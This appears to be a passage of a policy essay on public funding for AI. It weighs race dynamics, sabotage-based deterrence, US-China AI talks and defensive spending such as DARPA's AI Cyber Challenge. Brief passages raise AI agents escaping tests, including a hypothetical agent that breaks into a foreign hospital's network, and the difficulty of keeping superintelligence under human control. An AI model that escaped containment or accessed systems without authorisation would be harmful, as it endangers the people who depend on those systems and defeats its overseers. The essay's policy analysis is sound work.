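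A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's skill. The leader is ahead by Δ and takes care s. The other team can win only by taking less care than s − Δ, which gives it a score of almost s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it scores s × (1 − e) on average. It will cut corners to win whenever

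s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader therefore takes no more care than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 40%.

The model gives some support to public funding by the leading country. Raising the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the danger from 70% to 60%. But if the rival matches the funding, the danger stays at 70%, and if an alarmed rival cuts the lead to 0.2, the danger rises to 80%. More teams also tend to make the race more dangerous, which counts against funding a national champion merely to join in.

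Defenders of competition can answer that carelessness can also slow a developer down. A company whose agents break into other firms loses customers and may have to stop work while more reliable competitors continue. Real developers also release a series of AI systems and learn from each, while the teams in the model have only one chance. These are good reasons not to take the 70% literally, but they are weaker for a secret state project, which has an enemy to beat and no customers to lose.

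### Whether the race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a national race to superintelligence using the assumptions of its supporters. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, racing creates three dangers that grow with the size of that advantage. A rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the project is complete. A government in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of the system. Even if it wins and keeps control, the few people in charge would hold power that elections and courts could not check.

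They also think advocates have mistaken a trust dilemma between the two countries for a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. The scores here are only illustrative.

| One state's choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
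| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the trust dilemma, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it does better to press ahead even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

The two games differ only in the value of racing alone. Someone who believes that a government with a clear lead would probably keep control of its system, and use it decently, will put that value above 4 and want to race. Katzke and Futerman have no experiment that could prove such a person wrong. Under their argument, though, supporters of a race must hold an awkward pair of beliefs, that superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state and that the people who hurried to build it can manage it.

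It applies much more to the U.S.-China Commission's proposal, which named a race to AGI as its purpose, than to smaller purchases. Computers for secret logistics or a tool that repairs software do not threaten any rival's survival.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) shares the same fear but reaches a different conclusion. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a country's rivals to stop its bid for AI dominance, by force if necessary, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

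A threatened state would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt a training run through a cyber attack and, if that failed, openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling. Missile strikes on the data centres would come last. Because each state knows that the other can do this, neither should try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to strengthen this deterrence by making the escalation steps clear and building data centres away from cities. They also recommend limiting the spread of dangerous AI and making more chips at home.

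If they are right, public money for a single enormous project is a poor investment, because rivals would target the project. Suppose rivals could disable the capability three times in ten, whoever owned it. Then r drops from 0.5 to 0.35, and with p and q unchanged, a rise of only about three percentage points in the threat cancels the gain.

Nuclear deterrence is a shaky model for threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme. An American president would know whether a Soviet missile had hit Chicago, but may not know whether a Chinese training run is about to produce a decisive capability. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage has to happen before the rival gains that capability, on uncertain evidence, and the target may only have been training a better chatbot. A cyber attack might delay the work by only a few weeks. Developers can spread training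 over several sites and keep copies of the weights, so even missiles might not end a programme. A state that doubts it can stop its rival will therefore want to race.

The argument is stronger as a prediction than as advice. Governments do sabotage weapons programmes they fear. The United States and Israel, for example, are widely believed to have used the Stuxnet worm to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. A government planning a conspicuous AI project should expect something similar and budget for protection. Wang now sounds more worried about the technology than about any rival. In a 22 November essay, he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI.

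### The fear of giving up the lead

Officials who favour more spending reply that restraint would give China the advantage. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, and American officials have alleged that some Chinese tools were involved in cyber attacks, TechRadar reports. The race model offers a more credible version of this argument, because a leader that is further ahead can take more care. On this view, a country that lets its rival catch up loses both its security and its freedom to slow down.

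A government that declines to fund general capability does not give up the lead, because private companies keep spending. The argument that it does would be hard to answer if those companies were doing little. The situation would also change if investors withdrew while Chinese state banks kept lending, since a loss of confidence would affect China's public funding less. A government worried about that could prepare a plan and wait for signs that investors are withdrawing.

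The kind of lead the money would preserve also matters, since an advantage in chips lasts longer than one in models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this limits how far the two governments can cooperate.

### What the autumn talks produced

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed on any limit to what either may fund or build.

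China and the United States had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, during negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

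Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, and that it should prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The incident channel is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that made large AI companies report serious incidents. Clayton's Force may recommend such a system for the United States. The governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be to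 trigger an alert. Triolo suggested that unauthorised access by an AI agent to computers in either country should qualify, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that this is realistic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

A channel of this kind could lower d a little. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might think the intrusion was a deliberate attack and prepare to respond. A prompt warning would make that less likely, but only if Beijing believed it. Beijing might doubt the warning because a state that had attacked the hospital deliberately would also have reason to send one.

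At their meeting on 19 November, Xi told Trump that China and the US should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares the reported agreement with the pledge that President Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but vaguer, as it does not settle whether an officer must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

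A second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

### Whether verified limits would change the calculation

A limit that both sides obeyed could be worth more than the funding it replaced. With a possible loss of $1 trillion and the earlier values of p, q and r, the expected loss without public money is $130 billion. A joint limit that halved the probability of the threat would reduce the expected loss by $65 billion. The $46 billion programme would reduce it by only $30 billion, even if China did not react.

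The limit would also weaken the case for funding the capability. With p at 0.1, public funding prevents half as much loss, and a three-percentage-point rise in the threat is enough to cancel that benefit.

These calculations assume that the parties keep their word, which is hard to verify for AI. Large data centres are easy to see, and inspectors could count chips or measure electricity, but they would find it much harder to establish what the chips are doing. A ceiling on computing would also weaken as methods improved. At the rate of improvement between 2012 and 2023, the ceiling would have to fall to about a third of its original level after one year to hold performance steady. Inspectors would have to find a violation within a few months, before the violator gained a useful lead. A promise to keep humans in military decisions is even harder to check, because nobody outside the command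 post can tell whether an officer weighed a recommendation or approved it without thinking.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams can become more reckless when they know more about each other's skill, because the leader learns how much care it can drop and still stay ahead. By that reasoning, the two governments would be wiser to exchange test methods and evidence of safeguards than details of their best models' capabilities.

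In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is more practical than a ceiling on capability because each country could write the duties into its own law and publish some of the test results, and neither would have to open its military data centres. But these duties would not restrain models that a state keeps for itself, which are the ones a rival would fear most.

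A joint US-Chinese limit on advanced AI faces political obstacles. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and he has only two years left in office. The trade truce that has kept the two governments talking expires on 10 January 2027. Planners of a programme that takes five years to build should therefore not count on a joint limit, but they could include a point at which to cut the programme back if one is agreed.

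## Funding protection instead of general capability

A government that cannot count on an agreement with its rivals can still choose what to fund. One proposal is to first fund work that would reduce threats, such as repairing software flaws, detecting new pathogens, securing AI developers and making AI systems reliable, and to leave general capability to private investors. Such spending is also less likely to alarm a rival than funding general capability.

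### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the underlying idea, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore recommended trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus is far more useful if it arrives before the virus does.

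Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which limit the damage it can do. For AI, better containment of agents would be a safety technology, and repairing the software that agents might attack would be a defensive one. Funders can also support substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk.

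In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that developers should instead build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers defences that people can use without giving a central authority more power, a criterion that favours free repair tools over a single national AI project.

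The funding proposal is more modest than Bostrom's principle because it speeds up protection without delaying anything. Aguirre would also put legal limits on the computing used for AI. Anyone who thinks no defence could work against superintelligence will agree with him that funding protection is not enough.

### Why private buyers underpay

Suppose repairing a flaw in a free software library costs $50,000 and saves each of 10,000 organisations an expected loss of $100. The total benefit is $1 million, 20 times the cost, but no organisation will spend $50,000 to save $100. Each would rather wait for another to pay. The chance that someone makes the repair without public money (q in the decision rule) is therefore low.

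Detecting pathogens has the same problem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tests wastewater from aircraft for new virus variants. An early warning helps people who have never flown, and no airline could charge them for it. The system also detects natural outbreaks, so it would be useful even if nobody ever released an engineered virus.

The argument is weaker where one company has a lot to lose. A cloud provider that runs the library on millions of machines might pay for the whole repair. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, joined Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI in providing $12.5 million to help open-source projects fix security flaws faster. So q is well above zero for well-known software, but probably much lower for the customised control system of a small water plant.

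### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams had to build systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. AI models could do little of this work unaided at the time. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the challenge had $30.5 million in prizes and 42 entries. DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each at the start so that they could afford to compete. In August 2024, it selected seven finalists from all the teams and awarded them $2 million each (DARPA, 2024).

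The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software to collect the money, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). This condition lets others benefit too, since a winner that kept its system secret would have helped only its own customers.

The scoring favoured repairing flaws over finding them. A correct patch earned up to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and teams lost points for inaccurate ones. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs and wrote most of the flaws by hand so that AI models could not have seen them in training.

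The final ran for about 143 hours in 2025. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them. The teams found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal, although the two rounds used different software and the commercial models had improved in the meantime.

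DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is total spending on computing and AI models divided by the number of successful submissions. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives that total as $359,000. Several teams often submitted the same finding, and proving a flaw and patching it counted separately. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is still cheap, but it excludes the prizes and the two years of work spent building the systems.

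Many of the flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues, who include finalists and organisers, tried a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly by using language models to work out what kind of input a program expected.

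Reliability mattered more to the ranking than sophistication. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won by a wide margin partly because its system kept running after its closest competitors' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The results for patches are less encouraging. Researchers gave two simple AI repair tools the planted flaws. Human reviewers then examined every patch that passed the automatic checks and rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped a crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The finalists' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. A hospital that installed such patches without human review could easily replace one fault with another.

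### What the contest left behind

All seven teams published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found them largely unusable outside their original teams more than half a year later. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. The verdict is a little harsh, since some teams had released simpler versions, including one from Trail of Bits that runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues were also presenting their own solution, a free framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers. They used it to run Team Atlanta's system and found ten new flaws in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation took over the framework in April 2026, according to Diecks (2026) in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*.

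DARPA had anticipated some of this difficulty and offered another $1.4 million for work on real software, in increments of $10,000. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and that DARPA had paid out $830,000. Paying for use after the contest was sensible and, at about $10,000 per flaw, inexpensive.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to try them. Trail of Bits had more success. Its partnership with the US health department has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

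It is hard to say how much of this progress required public money. Commercial models learned to find flaws without a prize, so that progress would probably have happened anyway. The contest more likely made a difference by producing free tools and pushing teams to work on repair. Andrew Carney, who ran it for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that his conversations with infrastructure operators often centred on the systems' ability to check a patch before anyone installs it.

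### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public and gave defenders access first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 unnamed others that maintain important software. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices, so they cost the company less than their stated value.

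By then, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

OpenAI followed with a much larger commitment in September. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company wants defenders to use within about six months. It gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help.

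The companies paid, while the government mainly talked and received help. Anthropic reported continuing discussions with US officials about what Mythos Preview could do. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was also working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

Private money can take the place of public money, as with one of OpenAI's partners, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The centre provides threat warnings and emergency help to thousands of public bodies, including hospitals and schools. The federal government stopped funding it in September 2025. A year later, OpenAI announced a pilot with the centre to train public-sector and water-system defenders.

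While these offers last, a new public subsidy for the same access is hard to justify. The offers also serve the companies' interests, because a utility that builds its security around a subsidised model may become a paying customer. If the $1 billion runs out on schedule in about March 2027, utilities that cannot afford the normal price will lose access unless someone else pays. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Giving each of them $5,000 a year for AI tools and help with repairs would cost $250 million, about 0.5% of the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure.

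### Public money for safety and security research

Britain has the best-known public programme. Its government allocated an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI, and by 2025 the institute's budget was about £66 million a year. AISI also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, with contributions from partners including Anthropic and Amazon. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a research programme on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave.

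The American equivalent of AISI, the AI Safety Institute, began with much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. The administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, identifies work that companies are likely to neglect, such as slow research into why models develop unexpected abilities, or into failures that arise when many companies' agents interact and nobody is clearly liable.

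The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends a consortium led by DARPA and NSF in which the government pays for staff, companies lend models and computing, and universities do the research. AI Forge has much the same structure. The memo also proposes a fellowship for young researchers at about $40 million a year, and suggests that agencies could move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to security and reliability. That would be roughly $250 million to $500 million of the $5.05 billion in federal AI grants in 2024. Relying on reallocation alone would probably mean starting on a smaller scale, according to the memo.

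| Programme | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge prizes, 2023–25 | US government | $30.5 million |
| AI Forge | US government | $40 million |
| AISI, one year | UK government | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Early access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, about six months | OpenAI | $1 billion |
| AI infrastructure request, 2027 | US government, if Congress agrees | $46 billion |

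The $46 billion would fund AISI at that level for about 500 years, though this comparison exaggerates the imbalance because data centres cost far more than researchers and some of the Pentagon's computers would do defensive work. Governments also spend heavily on ordinary cyber security. President Biden's last budget request included about $13 billion for it at civilian agencies alone. The gap is still large enough that Congress could multiply the research budgets several times without noticeably reducing any capability programme, but it would have to do so gradually because qualified researchers are scarce.

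### When a repair helps the attacker

DARPA required teams to publish their code, which gave the tools to attackers as well as defenders. A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. They can then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

Let a be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves, while every system was still exposed. If defenders publish a patch first, a share u of systems stays unpatched, and attackers work out how to exploit the flaw with probability v. Publishing the patch reduces the average number of systems at risk if

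u × v < a

Suppose that u, the share of systems left unpatched, is 30% and attackers succeed half the time, so the left-hand side is 0.15. If only a few experts could have found the flaw and a is 0.05, publishing the patch triples the exposure. If AI raises a to 0.5, publishing it reduces exposure by 70%. Stronger attackers therefore strengthen the case for paying for repairs. Getting patches installed also helps, since cutting u from 30% to 10% reduces the exposure after publication by two-thirds.

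Installing a patch is often the slowest step in fixing a flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used in May, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Operators of industrial equipment may be unable to stop a machine to update it or to test whether the update will break it. A leaked Anthropic post predicted models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

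Volunteers who maintain free software have also received more reports than they can handle. Chin and colleagues note that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reported flaws after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed them. Woeste reports that one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, had found 62 flaws in 26 projects after the contest, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. That is a good record, but more than a third of the flaws remained unpatched. Public money would probably achieve more by paying people to check reports and apply patches than by funding another system to find flaws.

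A government may also want to keep some flaws secret. The US National Security Agency discovered the flaw that WannaCry later exploited, and used it for spying until someone stole and published its tools. If Congress pays for a search for flaws, it could require the agency to report them to maintainers by a fixed date, so that money meant for protection doesn't end up paying for cyberweapons.

### When defence needs a frontier model

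The finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools were much cheaper than using the leading models directly. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a commercial model and get little useful information. But the finalists have a reputation or a product to promote. Their systems also rely on language models from AI companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. If attackers have a better model than defenders, they will probably find flaws that the defenders missed.

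The proposal requires someone to fund general capability, but that need not be the government. As long as companies build frontier models and give defenders access, the government can spend its money on the rest of the work. It would still need access contracts, in case a company withheld its best model, and a modest amount of secure computing for work on secret code.

Research on reliability can also speed up general capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, came partly from safety research and later helped make chatbots commercially successful. Funders can reduce this effect by choosing research with little commercial value, such as research on containing an agent that is trying to escape, but a more reliable model will usually be easier to sell.

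Supporters of a national AI project could relabel it as protection, since almost any programme can be described as protecting someone. A practical test is whether what the money buys would still reduce harm if every rival had it too. Patched software, early detection of pathogens and better containment of AI agents pass this test. A model whose value depends on being ahead of everyone else's fails it.
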